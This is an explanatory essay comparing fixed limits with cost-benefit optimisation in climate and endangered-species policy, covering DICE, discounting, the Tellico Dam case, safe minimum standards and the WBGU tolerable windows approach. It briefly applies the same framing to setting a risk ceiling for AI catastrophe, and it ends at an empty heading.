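# Fixed Limits versus Cost-Benefit Optimal Warming in Climate Policy, and What Each Implies for a Ceiling on AI Risk

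## Two ways to decide how much warming to allow

Every climate policy accepts some amount of warming, even if it does not state a figure. The *Paris Agreement*, which governments adopted in December 2015, aims to hold the rise in global average temperature to "well below 2 °C" above pre-industrial levels, while pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C (official British text, Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2016). The clause justifies the lower figure by the risks and impacts it would avoid, and does not mention cost.

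William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, arrived at a much higher number by weighing costs against harm. He used DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), the best known of the integrated assessment models, which combine models of the economy and the climate. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Climate change*, Nordhaus (2018) reported that warming on the best path for the world passes 3°C by 2100. Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues, in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, put his figure at 3.5°C and noted that the world economy on such a path does not decarbonize until the next century. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, used the revised 2023 version of DICE and found a lower optimum of 2.6°C in 2100, compared with 3.6°C if current policies continue. The lower optimum is still well above the Paris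 limit.

The difference matters for legislation. When the United Kingdom bound itself to net-zero emissions by 2050, opponents in Parliament wanted more cost-benefit analysis first. Turner (2019), a former chair of the committee that advises the British government on climate targets, pointed out that net zero could come far later if the goal were 3.5°C. He thought Nordhaus's modelling was the wrong tool for a decision with such extreme uncertainty.

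### What each method takes as given

Cost-benefit analysis means choosing the policy whose benefits exceed its costs by the most, with everything measured on one scale. For warming, the analyst supplies estimates of the cost of cutting emissions and the harm done at each temperature, and a rule for comparing people who live at different times. The resulting temperature, which economists call the optimal warming, changes with these inputs. Coppens and Venmans (2025), in *The welfare properties of climate targets*, attribute the spread of published optima to uncertainty about damages, abatement costs and the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, and to ethical views on time and inequality. Some cost-benefit studies find an optimum between 1.5°C and 2°C, so the method does not in itself lead to a high one.

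A guardrail is an upper limit on harm, or on an indicator of harm such as temperature, that someone sets before comparing policies. The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) defines its guard rails as damage thresholds whose crossing would have intolerable consequences now or in the future. Scientists can say what is likely to happen at 2°C or 3°C, but whether those consequences are intolerable is a judgement, which the method requires at the start.

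More than one policy can keep warming within a guardrail. The usual next step is cost-effectiveness analysis, which finds the cheapest way to meet a target set outside the analysis. It takes the 2°C limit as given and computes one emissions path, its cost and the carbon price that would bring it about. The tolerable windows approach instead works backwards from the guardrails to find every emissions path that stays within them all, and leaves the choice among those paths to politics. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' climate science panel, classifies this approach as "guardrail analysis" and notes that its users have combined limits on climate impacts with social and economic constraints, so cost can be one of the limits. An earlier IPCC report described the approach as an extended and generalised form of cost-benefit analysis, which suggests that the two are not sharply distinct.

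Cost-effectiveness analysis is attractive because it needs no estimate of climate damage, but it ignores any harm that occurs below the limit. Coppens and Venmans explain the problem by comparing carbon dioxide with noise. Noise stops doing harm when its source falls silent, so the cheapest way to meet a well-chosen noise limit is also the best way. Carbon dioxide, however, accumulates, and two paths can both reach 2°C in 2100 even though one is warmer for decades beforehand. An analysis that counts only the cost of cutting emissions will tend to prefer the warmer path because it delays the spending.

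Coppens and Venmans measured the loss by adjusting the damages in a cost-benefit model until it reached the same temperature in 2100 as the target-based runs. For 1.5°C, the worst target capped the heat-trapping effect of greenhouse gases but let the world exceed the cap before 2100. It reduced welfare by $23 trillion over the century compared with the cost-benefit path. A cap on cumulative emissions came extremely close to the cost-benefit path. A fixed temperature limit can thus be met by different emissions paths, and the choice among them can change welfare by trillions of dollars. This comparison doesn't establish what the limit should be.

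Nordhaus argues in his lecture that a temperature target is questionable because it is set without regard to the cost of reaching it. He would reject a 1.5°C target if it required deep cuts in living standards in poor countries, but would aim for it if it turned out to be easy. His objection is strongest against a limit that its supporters would keep regardless of cost.

Supporters of guardrails reply that damage estimates are not fit for this purpose. A damage estimate has to put a money value on everything that warming changes. Nordhaus agrees that it does, and grants that critics have a stronger moral objection when the loss is human health or an entire island culture than when it is a wheat crop. But he argues that assigning some value is better than leaving the loss out. Supporters of guardrails answer that a rough value helps only if it is roughly right, and they doubt that anyone can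 know this for a climate outside human experience. As Coppens and Venmans summarise their case, deep uncertainty and immense risks are reasons to start from the earth sciences.

### Costs, damages and the price of a tonne

Abatement cost is the cost of reducing emissions, usually given as a share of world output. In his lecture, Nordhaus averaged six energy models and found that halving emissions would cost slightly more than 1% of output and eliminating them about 3.5%. Doubling the cut more than triples the cost because the cheaper reductions come first. These estimates assume that every country takes part and that policies are efficient, and Nordhaus thought that realistic assumptions might double the costs.

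The other curve, the damage function, gives the share of output lost at each level of warming. In DICE the loss grows with the square of the temperature rise, so doubling the warming quadruples the loss. Barrage and Nordhaus put it at 3.1% of output at 3°C and 7.0% at 4.5°C. These estimates are much less certain than those behind the first curve. The 2016 version of DICE put the loss at about 2% at 3°C, and Barrage and Nordhaus also ran their new model with 9% as an alternative.

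The social cost of carbon is the present value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, over all the years that tonne warms the planet. In cost-benefit analysis, the world should keep cutting emissions until avoiding another tonne would cost as much as the harm it would do. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate the social cost of carbon for 2020 at $50 a tonne on the optimal path and $66 under current policies, which lead to a hotter world where an extra tonne does more harm.

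### Discounting over a century

"Present value" hides the most disputed step. Most of the cost of cutting emissions falls early and most of the benefit falls late, so the result depends heavily on the social discount rate, the yearly rate at which an analyst marks down future consumption when comparing it with consumption today. Most climate economists derive it from the Ramsey rule, which takes its name from the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

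discount rate = *δ* + *η* × *g*

Here *δ* is pure time preference, the discount applied to later people's well-being simply because they live later, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. The elasticity of marginal utility, *η*, is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1%. The second term therefore discounts the future because future people will be richer, and it would be zero if consumption stopped growing.

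For the 2016 version of DICE, *Projections and Uncertainties About Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2016) sets *δ* at 1.5% a year and *η* at 1.45. With growth of 2% a year, the rule gives a discount rate of 1.5 + 1.45 × 2 = 4.4%. A loss of $1,000 a hundred years from now then counts as $1,000 / 1.044¹⁰⁰, or about $13 today, so it would not be worth spending $14 now to prevent it.

Hänsel and colleagues calculate that a pure time preference of 1.5% reduces the weight given to the well-being of someone living a century from now by 77%. People then would also be about seven times richer, and with *η* at 1.45 this alone reduces the value of a dollar to 6 cents. The researchers' alternative values, the medians from a survey of experts, are 0.5% for *δ* and 1 for *η*. With these values and unchanged climate assumptions, the discount rate drops to 2.5% and the same $1,000 loss counts as about $85, more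 than six times as much as before.

Nordhaus chose his values so that the model would reproduce the returns investors earn. He argues that climate spending competes with other investments and should have to match their returns. Others, including Nicholas Stern in his 2006 review for the British government, choose the values on ethical grounds and get a rate nearer 1%. At that rate the $1,000 counts as about $370. Better market data alone cannot settle the disagreement, because it is partly about what one generation owes another. Moving from a constant 5% rate to a constant 1% rate raises the social cost of carbon for 2020 in DICE from $32 to $485.

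### Two curves and two answers

An example with invented numbers shows how the methods differ. Suppose the world will warm by 4°C if nobody cuts emissions. Holding warming to a lower temperature *T* costs (4 − *T*)² percent of output, and the remaining warming does damage worth 0.35*T*² percent of output. The example leaves out time, so discounting does not apply yet.

| Warming allowed | Abatement cost (% of output) | Damage (% of output) | Total (% of output) |
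|---|---|---|---|
| 4°C (no policy) | 0.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 3.5°C | 0.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| 2.96°C | 1.1 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 2.5°C | 2.3 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 2°C | 4.0 | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| 1.5°C | 6.3 | 0.8 | 7.0 |

(Because of rounding, some rows do not add up exactly.)

Cost-benefit analysis minimizes the sum of the cost of limiting warming and the damage from the warming that remains. Lowering the limit slightly adds cost at the rate 2(4 − *T*) and avoids damage at the rate 0.7*T*. These rates are equal at *T* = 4/1.35, about 2.96°C, where the total is about 4.1% of output. The total changes little near that point, and stopping at 2.5°C instead adds only 0.3 percentage points.

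Someone who starts with a 2°C guardrail goes straight to the fifth row. Abatement costs 4% of output and the remaining damage is 1.4%, for a total of 5.4%, about 1.3 points above the minimum. Cost-effectiveness analysis would include the 4% but not the 1.4%. Based on the two curves, the limit is too strict, and it has a shadow price, which is the gain from relaxing a binding limit by one unit.

How seriously to take that verdict depends on the damage curve. If damages were *T*² percent of output, which is 9% at 3°C, the optimum would be exactly 2°C and the two approaches would agree. When Barrage and Nordhaus put damages of 9% at 3°C into DICE, the 2°C target likewise passed the cost-benefit test. The toy example matches this result so closely only by luck, since its abatement curve is made up. With the older estimate of 2% at 3°C, the example's optimum rises to about 3.3°C. Discounting also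 raises the optimum. If damages arrive so much later than costs that the analyst counts them at half weight, the optimum is 3.4°C.

In his 2016 paper, Nordhaus wrote that a 2°C target requires assuming that damages are higher overall or rise sharply around 2°C, and that existing damage studies showed neither. It is fair to ask for such evidence from a government that claims to be minimising total cost. But a government may also hold that nobody knows the damage curve well enough to minimise total cost, and regard the extra 1.3% of output as the price of avoiding temperatures at which the damage formula might fail badly. Barrage and Nordhaus warn that their function is suitable only for warming up to about 4°C and does not reflect possible thresholds.

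The same two curves appear when the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI replaces temperature. Lowering that probability raises the cost of precautions and delay but reduces the expected loss. A government or a developer can minimize the total of the two and accept the resulting probability, or it can set a risk ceiling (a maximum acceptable probability) and then work out the cost of staying below it.

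## The snail darter and the safe minimum standard

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 set a limit on harm that made no allowance for cost. Section 7 required federal agencies to ensure that their actions would not jeopardize the continued existence of an endangered species or destroy its critical habitat. Five years later the Supreme Court enforced that requirement against a nearly finished dam that threatened the snail darter, a fish about as long as a finger. Economists had meanwhile developed a softer limit called the safe minimum standard, which keeps a species or resource above a survival threshold unless the cost is unacceptably large.

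### The Tellico Dam

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal development agency, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. According to EBSCO's account, the snail darter went onto the endangered list in October 1975, and a coalition of environmentalists, farmers and landowners sued to stop construction. As far as anyone knew, the fish lived only in the stretch of river that the reservoir would flood.

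In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in favor of protecting the snail darter. Chief Justice Warren Burger concluded that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost". The Court did not weigh the dam against the darter because, in its view, Congress had already settled the matter. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Tennessee Valley Auth. v. Hill* (1978), the Act gave endangered species priority over the "primary missions" of federal agencies and had no exception that would cover Tellico.

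Within months, Congress set up the Endangered Species Committee, made up of six senior federal officials and a representative of the affected state, and gave it the power to exempt projects. According to Davenport (2026), of the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife, the members must decide whether a project's importance "clearly outweighs" the species' survival and recovery. This power earned the committee the nickname "God Squad".

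The committee considered Tellico first and unanimously refused the exemption in January 1979 on economic grounds. It found that, even excluding the money TVA had already spent, finishing the dam and flooding the valley's farmland would cost more than the project would return. The committee therefore never had to decide how much a species was worth. Later that year, Congress added a clause to a spending bill ordering TVA to complete the dam regardless of the Act, and the reservoir filled.

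The snail darter survived. Biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers, and from 1980 they found previously unknown populations. The government reclassified the fish as threatened in 1984 and took it off the list in 2022. In January 2025 a team led by Yale University biologists reported that it had never been a separate species. They classed it, based on its anatomy and DNA, as an eastern population of the stargazing darter, which was already known from west of the Mississippi.

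Opponents of the ruling can fairly say that the Court stopped a dam to prevent an extinction that would not have happened. But nobody could have known this in 1978, and the fish survived partly because its listing prompted people to move it and look for more. The Act also protects distinct populations, so the new classification alone would not have removed the legal case. The episode still shows that an estimate of irreversible harm can be wrong, and that a fixed limit does not protect against such errors.

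### Ciriacy-Wantrup's rule

Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the safe minimum standard in his 1952 book *Resource Conservation*. It applies to renewable resources with a "critical zone", a range below which a decline can no longer be reversed economically. Examples include animal species, scenic land and the storage capacity of groundwater basins. A community meets the standard by staying out of the critical zone.

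Seidl and Tisdell (2000) argue in *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard* that later writers dropped much of Ciriacy-Wantrup's original concept. He defined irreversibility in economic terms, so it depended on technology, wants and institutions and could set in well before the last animal died. He preferred to define the standard by practices or conditions, because the critical number for a given species is usually unknown. He also wrote that society should meet the standard "under all conditions" and at the lowest total cost, which makes his rule a form of cost-effectiveness analysis with a biological target.

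He justified it by comparison with insurance, where a household pays a small, certain premium to avoid a large, uncertain loss. The argument depends on the premium being small. Bishop (1972), in *Conceptual Economic Issues in Conserving the California Condor*, gives Ciriacy-Wantrup's reasons for thinking it usually is. If people act early, the cost is low both in absolute terms and compared with the possible loss and national spending on defence or public health. Seidl and Tisdell doubt that this still holds, because pressure on nature has grown so much since the 1950s.

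Richard Bishop, an agricultural economist, applied the safe minimum standard to the condor in *The Economics of Endangered Species* (1977). Only about 50 of these vultures were left, and their main nesting area was also promising for oil. He estimated that protecting them meant forgoing about $3 million a year in benefits, which was probably an overestimate. That was perhaps 1% of what Americans spent on chewing gum. He admitted that a single species is an easy case, and left the cost of saving many at once to further research.

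The size of the possible loss is harder to establish. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, discuss estimates by the economists David Simpson and Amy Craft of what species are worth as sources of new drugs. Simpson and Craft put the value of one more species at about $33,000 and the cost of losing a quarter of all species at $111 billion, or about 0.01% of projected world output. At that value, saving the condor would not come close to justifying its cost. Bishop and Scott object that the estimate covers only medicines and assumes that one drug can easily replace another. In a later paper, Craft and Simpson concluded that the value depends on the choice of model.

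### A game against nature

In *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (1978), Bishop tried to give the safe minimum standard a firmer basis in game theory. He treated the decision as a game between society and nature in which nobody knows the probability of nature's moves. Under the minimax loss rule, society chooses the option whose largest possible loss is smallest.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that it costs $30 million to save a plant known to cure a disease that has not yet appeared and may never appear. If the disease arrives and there is no cure, the loss is $300 million.

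| Loss in $ million | Disease never appears | Disease appears | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the plant | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Develop the land | 0 | 300 | 300 |

Preserving the plant limits the loss to $30 million, so it is the minimax loss choice. Bishop recognized in his 1977 paper that the rule is extremely cautious. If the worst possible loss were $300 million, society would have to spend as much as $299,999,999 to avoid it, however unlikely the loss. He noted that people don't behave this way when they drive cars or buy insurance, so he added the exception for unacceptably large costs.

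A worse problem appeared in 1991, when Ready and Bishop, in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, found a second, equally plausible game that gave the opposite answer. In this version of the example, the disease is already here, and the uncertainty is about whether the plant contains a cure.

| Loss in $ million | Plant holds no cure | Plant holds the cure | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
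| Preserve the plant | 330 | 30 | 330 |
| Develop the land | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The worst case is now that society pays to save the plant and suffers the disease anyway, so development is the minimax-loss choice, even though the cost of preservation and the value of a cure have not changed. Ready and Bishop concluded that game theory could not justify the safe minimum standard.

Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations*, replied that the decision rule, minimax loss, was at fault. The second table adds $300 million to both entries in the first table's left-hand column. That loss occurs whichever option society chooses, so it should not affect the choice. The mathematician John Milnor called this principle bonus invariance, and minimax loss violates it.

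Palmini proposed minimax regret instead. Regret is the difference between the loss from a choice and the smallest loss that was possible in the circumstances that came about. Both tables give the same regrets:

| Regret in $ million | Plant turns out useless | Plant turns out vital | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the plant | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Develop the land | 0 | 270 | 270 |

Preservation has the smaller maximum regret, so the rule favours it in both games. The rule is also less extreme, because in this example it favours preservation only while the cost is below $150 million, half the value of the cure, and would reject Bishop's $299,999,999 premium. Palmini therefore describes the standard as contingent on the development benefits forgone rather than absolute.

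With only two options and two possible states of the world, minimax regret gives the same answer as treating the two states as equally likely. An ordinary cost-benefit analyst who thought the plant had a 5% chance of being vital would put the expected benefit of saving it at $15 million and decide not to save it. The choice between the methods therefore depends on whether anyone can defend a figure like 5%. Bishop and Scott argue that nobody can do so for species. They add that often nobody can fill in the table either, because a species may have uses no one has imagined. Minimax regret doesn't solve this second problem, since using it also requires a value for the cure, as minimax loss does.

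### Agreement between moral theories

Alan Randall and Michael Farmer, also economists, defended the standard in 1995 on ethical grounds rather than with game theory. According to Bishop and Scott, they examined three major schools of ethics and found that each could support a safe minimum standard to protect later generations. Randall and Farmer wanted to take biodiversity out of routine trade-offs, in which giving up 90 cents' worth of it for a dollar's worth of ground beef counts as a gain. They would let society set the standard aside, but only after what they called a "serious and searching decision process".

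This argument is useful in politics, where people with different moral views have to agree on a rule. It helps less with particular decisions, because someone who cares about total well-being and someone who believes in duties to future generations may both want a standard and still disagree about when to abandon it.

### When an optimizing planner stops at the edge

Margolis and Nævdal (2004), in *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems*, asked whether a planner who simply maximizes welfare would ever adopt such a limit. In their model, a pollutant builds up over time but poses no risk of catastrophe below a threshold. Above the threshold, the annual risk rises with the amount of excess pollutant, at first by *λ* per unit.

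The planner can hold the pollutant at the edge by cutting emissions by *k* units, which costs *ck*²/2 a year. A catastrophe would cost *A* a year for ever. The discount rate is *r*, and a fraction *δ* of the pollutant decays each year. Letting the stock rise one unit past the edge saves abatement worth (*r* + *δ*)*ck* a year. It also adds *λ* to the yearly risk of a loss whose present value is (*A* − *ck*²/2)/*r*. Staying at the edge is optimal when the added risk costs at least as much as the saving, which gives the condition:

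*A* ≥ *ck*²/2 + *cr*(*r* + *δ*)*k*/*λ*

Suppose *c* = 1, *k* = 2, *r* = 4% and *δ* = 1%, so that stopping at the edge costs 2 units a year. If *λ* is 0.001, the planner should stop there when a catastrophe would cost at least 6 units a year. If the risk rises only a tenth as steeply, the threshold is 42 units a year. If the risk starts from zero with zero slope, the first small step past the edge adds almost no risk, so the planner accepts some risk however large the finite cost of a catastrophe.

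A regulator can use this result without exact values, because minimum estimates of *A* and *λ* are enough to show that the limit is worth keeping. The same formula gives a maximum acceptable cost for keeping it. Margolis and Nævdal thus define "unacceptably large" numerically, at least where someone can defend those minimum estimates.

In the model, the best policy is to stop where risk begins, with no further safety margin. If the location of that point is unknown, Margolis and Nævdal suggest using the lowest level at which it might lie. This works only if the risk rises noticeably from there. If the point is equally likely to be anywhere in a wide range, the average risk barely rises at first above the bottom of the range, and the argument for stopping exactly there no longer holds. The same problem applies to climate thresholds.

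### "Unless the cost is unacceptably large"

Ciriacy-Wantrup's formulation does not include Bishop's exception, and Seidl and Tisdell complain that the exception encouraged others to treat the standard as a variant of cost-benefit analysis. In *Safe Minimum Standards*, for example, Crowards (1998) calls the standard a supplement to cost-benefit analysis.

Bishop's 1977 paper shows how similar the two approaches can be. He describes a cautious form of cost-benefit analysis that the economists John Krutilla and Anthony Fisher had developed for natural areas. The analyst first checks whether the development is worthwhile before counting any environmental damage, a test that Tellico failed. If a project passes, the analyst subtracts the measurable benefits of preservation. Even if development still comes out ahead, preservation gets the benefit of the doubt, because some of its benefits have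 no measurable price. These include the value people may place on knowing that a species exists and the value of waiting for better information before doing something irreversible.

Bishop restated this method as a rule to preserve unless the measurable cost is so large that the full benefits are in all probability smaller. His own rule, the safe minimum standard, has almost the same wording but requires a different judgment. Suppose that saving the condor has a measurable net cost of $1 million a year. Under Krutilla and Fisher's method, an analyst judges whether the unmeasured benefits are likely to exceed $1 million a year. Under the safe minimum standard, society decides whether $1 million a year is too much to ask of people alive today to spare later generations the risk. Bishop regarded this as a question of fairness between generations that economists could not answer, though they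 could estimate the cost.

The clause therefore brings back the cost side of cost-benefit analysis. It also brings back the benefit side, since a government that would pay $3 million a year for the condor but not $300 million has implicitly put its value somewhere in between. But that range is very wide, and within it conventional analysts tend to count a benefit as zero if nobody can measure it, while those using the safe minimum standard presume the benefit is large enough until someone shows that the cost is excessive. In Palmini's words, this transfers the "burden of argument" from preservationists to developers.

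How much it matters who bears the burden of proof depends on the standard of proof, which Seidl and Tisdell treat as a separate question. If a developer only has to show that costs exceed measured benefits by a dollar, the rule is ordinary cost-benefit analysis with the burden of proof shifted to the developer. It is nearly a fixed limit if the developer has to show that the cost would be ruinous. The phrase "unacceptably large" is compatible with either standard, so in practice the rule's strictness depends on the procedure for granting exceptions.

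The American procedure was meant to be demanding. National Parks Traveler's *The God Squad* explains that the committee normally votes on an application only after an administrative law judge has held a trial-like hearing and a detailed report has been written. Until 2026 the committee had granted two exemptions. *The God Squad from Hell*, by the environmental group NRDC, says they were for a dam that threatened the whooping crane and a 1992 logging project in northern spotted owl territory. The government later withdrew the logging project.

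On 31 March 2026 the committee met for the first time in more than 30 years. It took 15 minutes to exempt oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico, according to Notice & Comment's *An Endangered Species Act Exemption Reveals Distrust of Process, Congress, and Courts*. Federal scientists had found a year earlier that these activities could jeopardize the endangered Rice's whale. Deceleration, an environmental news site, says 51 of these whales remain.

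Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had requested the exemption under a national-security provision. The committee had never met under that provision before, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond notes in *Endangered Species Act 'God Squad' Exempts Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who chairs the committee, said that once the Secretary of War makes a security finding, the committee "shall grant" the exemption. On that reading, the members have no costs or benefits to weigh, and nobody has to show that protecting the whale would cost too much. In June a federal court dismissed a lawsuit over the scientific analysis behind the drilling approvals because the exemption had made the suit moot. Jones (2026), in *Gulf Energy Development Ruling Raises Risks*, notes that the court did not rule on whether the analysis was sound.

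## The German advisory council's 1995 climate window

Climate policy had no threshold as obvious as extinction, which gave the Endangered Species Act its limit. In the UN climate convention of 1992, governments promised to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" but did not say how much warming was dangerous. The German advisory council, WBGU, proposed an answer in March 1995, shortly before the convention's first conference, in Berlin.

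WBGU's *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995) was the first use of the tolerable windows approach, which works backwards from a limit. Most studies at the time began with assumptions about population and economic growth, derived emissions from them and then calculated the warming. Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues, one of whom had developed the idea for the council, set out the full mathematics in *The Tolerable Windows Approach* (1999).

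### Two principles and two bounds

The council started from two principles, the preservation of creation and the prevention of excessive costs. It set a separate limit for each rather than measuring both on one scale, so a gain on one could not make up for a failure on the other.

The first principle became a limit on the global average temperature. Today's ecosystems took shape during the recent ice ages and the warm periods between them, and the council expected drastic changes if the climate left the temperature range of those periods. The warmest period was the last interglacial, at 16.1°C. The council added a margin of 0.5°C to get 16.6°C, which is 2°C above the pre-industrial 14.6°C. The global average was 15.3°C in 1995, which left 1.3°C of warming before the limit.

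The second principle became a limit on the speed of warming. The council counted the costs of damage and adaptation but left out the cost of cutting emissions, because it thought the wider effects of cutting them were still too hard to quantify. It set the highest bearable loss at 5% of world output, since economists expected losses of 3–5% over many decades to disrupt society seriously. For comparison, West Germany was transferring about 5% of national output to the East each year, which Petschel-Held and colleagues say had brought the country close to the limit of its financial capacity.

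To convert this percentage into a rate of warming, the council looked at studies of a doubling of carbon dioxide. Most put the yearly cost at 1–2% of world output, for warming of about 0.2°C per decade. These studies omitted droughts, floods and storms, and interactions with other problems such as soil degradation. With those included, the council judged that 0.2°C per decade could already cost 5%. Petschel-Held and colleagues put the figure at 4–5%. No calculation supports the step from 1–2% to 5%, and the council described its damage assumptions as an "educated guess". It also defended the bound on ecological grounds. Ecosystems would probably struggle to adapt to warming faster than 0.1°C per decade, so 0.2°C was lenient.

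In the council's formula, the cost grows with the square of the speed of warming, so warming at 0.1°C per decade costs a quarter of the maximum, or 1.25% of output. In the last degree below the temperature limit, adaptation becomes harder and the same speed costs more. To keep the cost within 5% there, warming must not exceed 0.2 × √(16.6 − *T*) degrees per decade, where *T* is the current temperature. Half a degree from the limit, the maximum speed is about 0.14°C per decade, and at the limit it is zero. The area inside these bounds is the tolerable window.

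The rate bound therefore depends on the kind of monetary damage estimate that many supporters of guardrails distrust. The formula also counts only the cost of adapting to change, so it oddly assigns no cost to a stable climate 1.9°C warmer than the pre-industrial one. In DICE, by contrast, the loss depends on the level of warming.

### A climate model in three equations

To convert the window into emissions, Petschel-Held and colleagues used a very simple model of carbon dioxide and temperature:

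d*F*/d*t* = *E*

d*C*/d*t* = *BF* + *βE* − *σ*(*C* − *C*₁)

d*T*/d*t* = *μ* ln(*C*/*C*₁) − *α*(*T* − *T*₁)

Here *E* is yearly emissions and *F* is the total people have emitted so far, both in billions of tonnes of carbon (GtC). *C* is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, in parts per million (ppm), and *T* is the global temperature. The pre-industrial values are *C*₁ = 290 ppm and *T*₁ = 14.6°C.

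The first equation adds each year's emissions to the total. In the second, each GtC emitted initially raises the carbon dioxide concentration by *β* = 0.47 ppm. The ocean then removes the excess at *σ* = 2.15% a year, while the *BF* term, with *B* = 0.00151, accounts for the roughly 15% of all emissions that stay in the air in the long run. In the third equation, carbon dioxide warms the planet in proportion to the logarithm of its concentration (*μ* = 0.087), and the planet loses heat faster as it warms (*α* = 0.017). With these values, doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the world by about 3.5°C.

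If the temperature settles at 16.6°C and nothing is changing any more, the left-hand sides of the equations are all zero. The first equation then gives *E* = 0. The third gives ln(*C*/290) = 0.017 × 2/0.087 = 0.39, so the concentration is 429 ppm. The second gives *F* = (*σ*/*B*) × (*C* − 290), or about 1,975 GtC, which is the long-run limit on cumulative emissions. People had emitted 426 GtC by 1995, which left about 1,550 GtC.

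That is less than half of the world's fossil fuel resources, which one contemporary estimate put at 3,500 GtC. The council's own statement gives just under 1,600 GtC, or as much as 2,000 GtC with other plausible parameters. In every case, emissions must eventually fall almost to zero.

### The spike, and how to remove it

The long-run total doesn't show how much the world can emit by 2050 or 2100, so Petschel-Held and colleagues looked for the path that allows the largest cumulative emissions by any given date without leaving the window. Using optimal control theory, they found that this path reaches the edge of the window as fast as possible and then stays on it. Early emissions are an advantage in this model because a higher concentration makes the ocean absorb more carbon, which leaves room for further emissions.

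In 1995 the model world was warming at only about 0.07°C per decade, well below the limit of 0.2°C. According to the third equation, it would warm at exactly the limit if the concentration were about 418 ppm instead of 360 ppm. Adding those 58 ppm would take about 125 GtC, or about 16 years of emissions at the 1995 rate. The problem doesn't limit how much people can emit at once, so in the solution they emit all 125 GtC immediately.

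The rest of the path is nearly as strange. Emissions rise to 8.5 GtC a year by 2010 and drop by a quarter the next year, when the temperature enters the last degree of the window. They fall to 0.8 GtC as warming reaches 2°C, then jump to 2.9 GtC because the ocean is still absorbing carbon.

The solution is mathematically correct, but Petschel-Held and colleagues stress that a more sensible one requires changing the assumptions, which is not a task for science alone. They required emissions to bend smoothly away from their rising trend and then fall by constant percentages. The best such path turns over three years, starting in 2000. Emissions then fall by 0.91% a year until 2155 and 0.25% a year after that.

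| Emissions allowed after 1995 (GtC) | Exact solution, with spike | Smooth path |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 475 | 370 |
| By 2100 | 640 | 585 |
| By 2195 | 865 | about 800 |
| In the long run | about 1,550 | about 1,550 |

The smooth path gives up 22% of the allowance by 2050 but only 7% by 2195. Even the exact solution leaves about 45% of the long-run total to be emitted after 2195, because the ocean takes centuries to absorb the carbon. The 1,550 GtC figure alone would therefore be a poor guide for 21st-century policy.

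The council also calculated what would happen if emissions first kept growing as before. The climate would reach the edge of the window in less than 30 years, and the world would then have to cut emissions by about 40% within a few years. Delaying the cuts would allow only 2% more emissions over two centuries than the smooth path. This is a strong argument for starting early, and it does not require estimating what the cuts would cost.

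The smooth path still allowed too many emissions because the model left out methane and other greenhouse gases. WBGU (1997) concluded that the path would stay within its guardrails only if it also covered gases other than carbon dioxide.

### Emissions corridors

Because many emissions paths respect the guardrails, Petschel-Held and colleagues calculated emissions corridors, which give the highest and lowest emissions possible in each year on any such path. For this step, they added a limit on how fast society can change course, allowing emissions to rise or fall by no more than 2% a year.

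An emissions path that leaves the corridor is certain to break a guardrail, but a path that stays inside can break one too. Zickfeld and Bruckner (2003) explain in *Reducing the Risk of Abrupt Climate Change* that a computer calculates the upper edge one date at a time. It finds the path with the highest emissions in, say, 2060, then starts again for 2065. Different paths touch the edge in different years, and no path can follow it all the way. In the WBGU case, emissions in 2200 can be as high as 6.1 GtC, but only if they fall by 2% a year until 2105 before rising again.

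To get a reliable test, Petschel-Held and colleagues considered only simple paths, in which emissions grow for a while, turn and then decline at a constant rate, and checked them one by one. Emissions could grow for at most about 15 more years, and long-lasting cuts of 2% a year then had to follow immediately. The turn could take up to 30 years if it began at once. The slowest acceptable decline was 0.7% a year, and it also had to begin at once.

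They then tightened the rate bound from 0.2°C to 0.1°C per decade and found that no path was left. The council expected ecosystems to struggle if warming went faster than 0.1°C per decade. Guardrails avoid trade-offs only when all of them can be respected at once, so a government that took this figure as its guardrail would have had to accept either faster cuts or more damage to nature.

Other researchers replaced the temperature bound with limits on specific impacts. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes work by Ferenc Tóth and colleagues, who asked how long the world could delay emission cuts and still keep the share of ecosystems transformed by climate change below 30% worldwide. They found that unrestrained growth in emissions until 2040 would make this impossible. To keep the loss of potential crop yields in South Asia below 10%, cuts would have to start by 2015. The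 second result depends on a single climate model's projection for the region, a general weakness of guardrails for local impacts.

Zickfeld and Bruckner calculated emissions corridors that protect the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry heat to north-western Europe. Warming and extra fresh water make the northern Atlantic less dense, which weakens the flow. In their four-box model, the circulation cannot recover once it becomes too weak, so they required it to stay above 10 million cubic metres per second. They also limited emissions cuts to 1.5% a year and allowed at least 20 years for emissions to move from growth to decline.

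With best-guess parameters, the corridor was wider than the range between the low and high emissions scenarios used for comparison. It allowed carbon dioxide to reach about 1,300 ppm and the world to warm by about 5.5°C. With the most pessimistic values for the climate's sensitivity and for the flow of fresh water, the corridor almost vanished, and even the low scenario left it before 2050. A guardrail that protects one part of the climate system can be far too loose to protect the rest, and the width of the corridor may depend mostly on physics that is still uncertain. Later studies dealt with this uncertainty by limiting the probability of a shutdown.

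### Four climate boundaries at once

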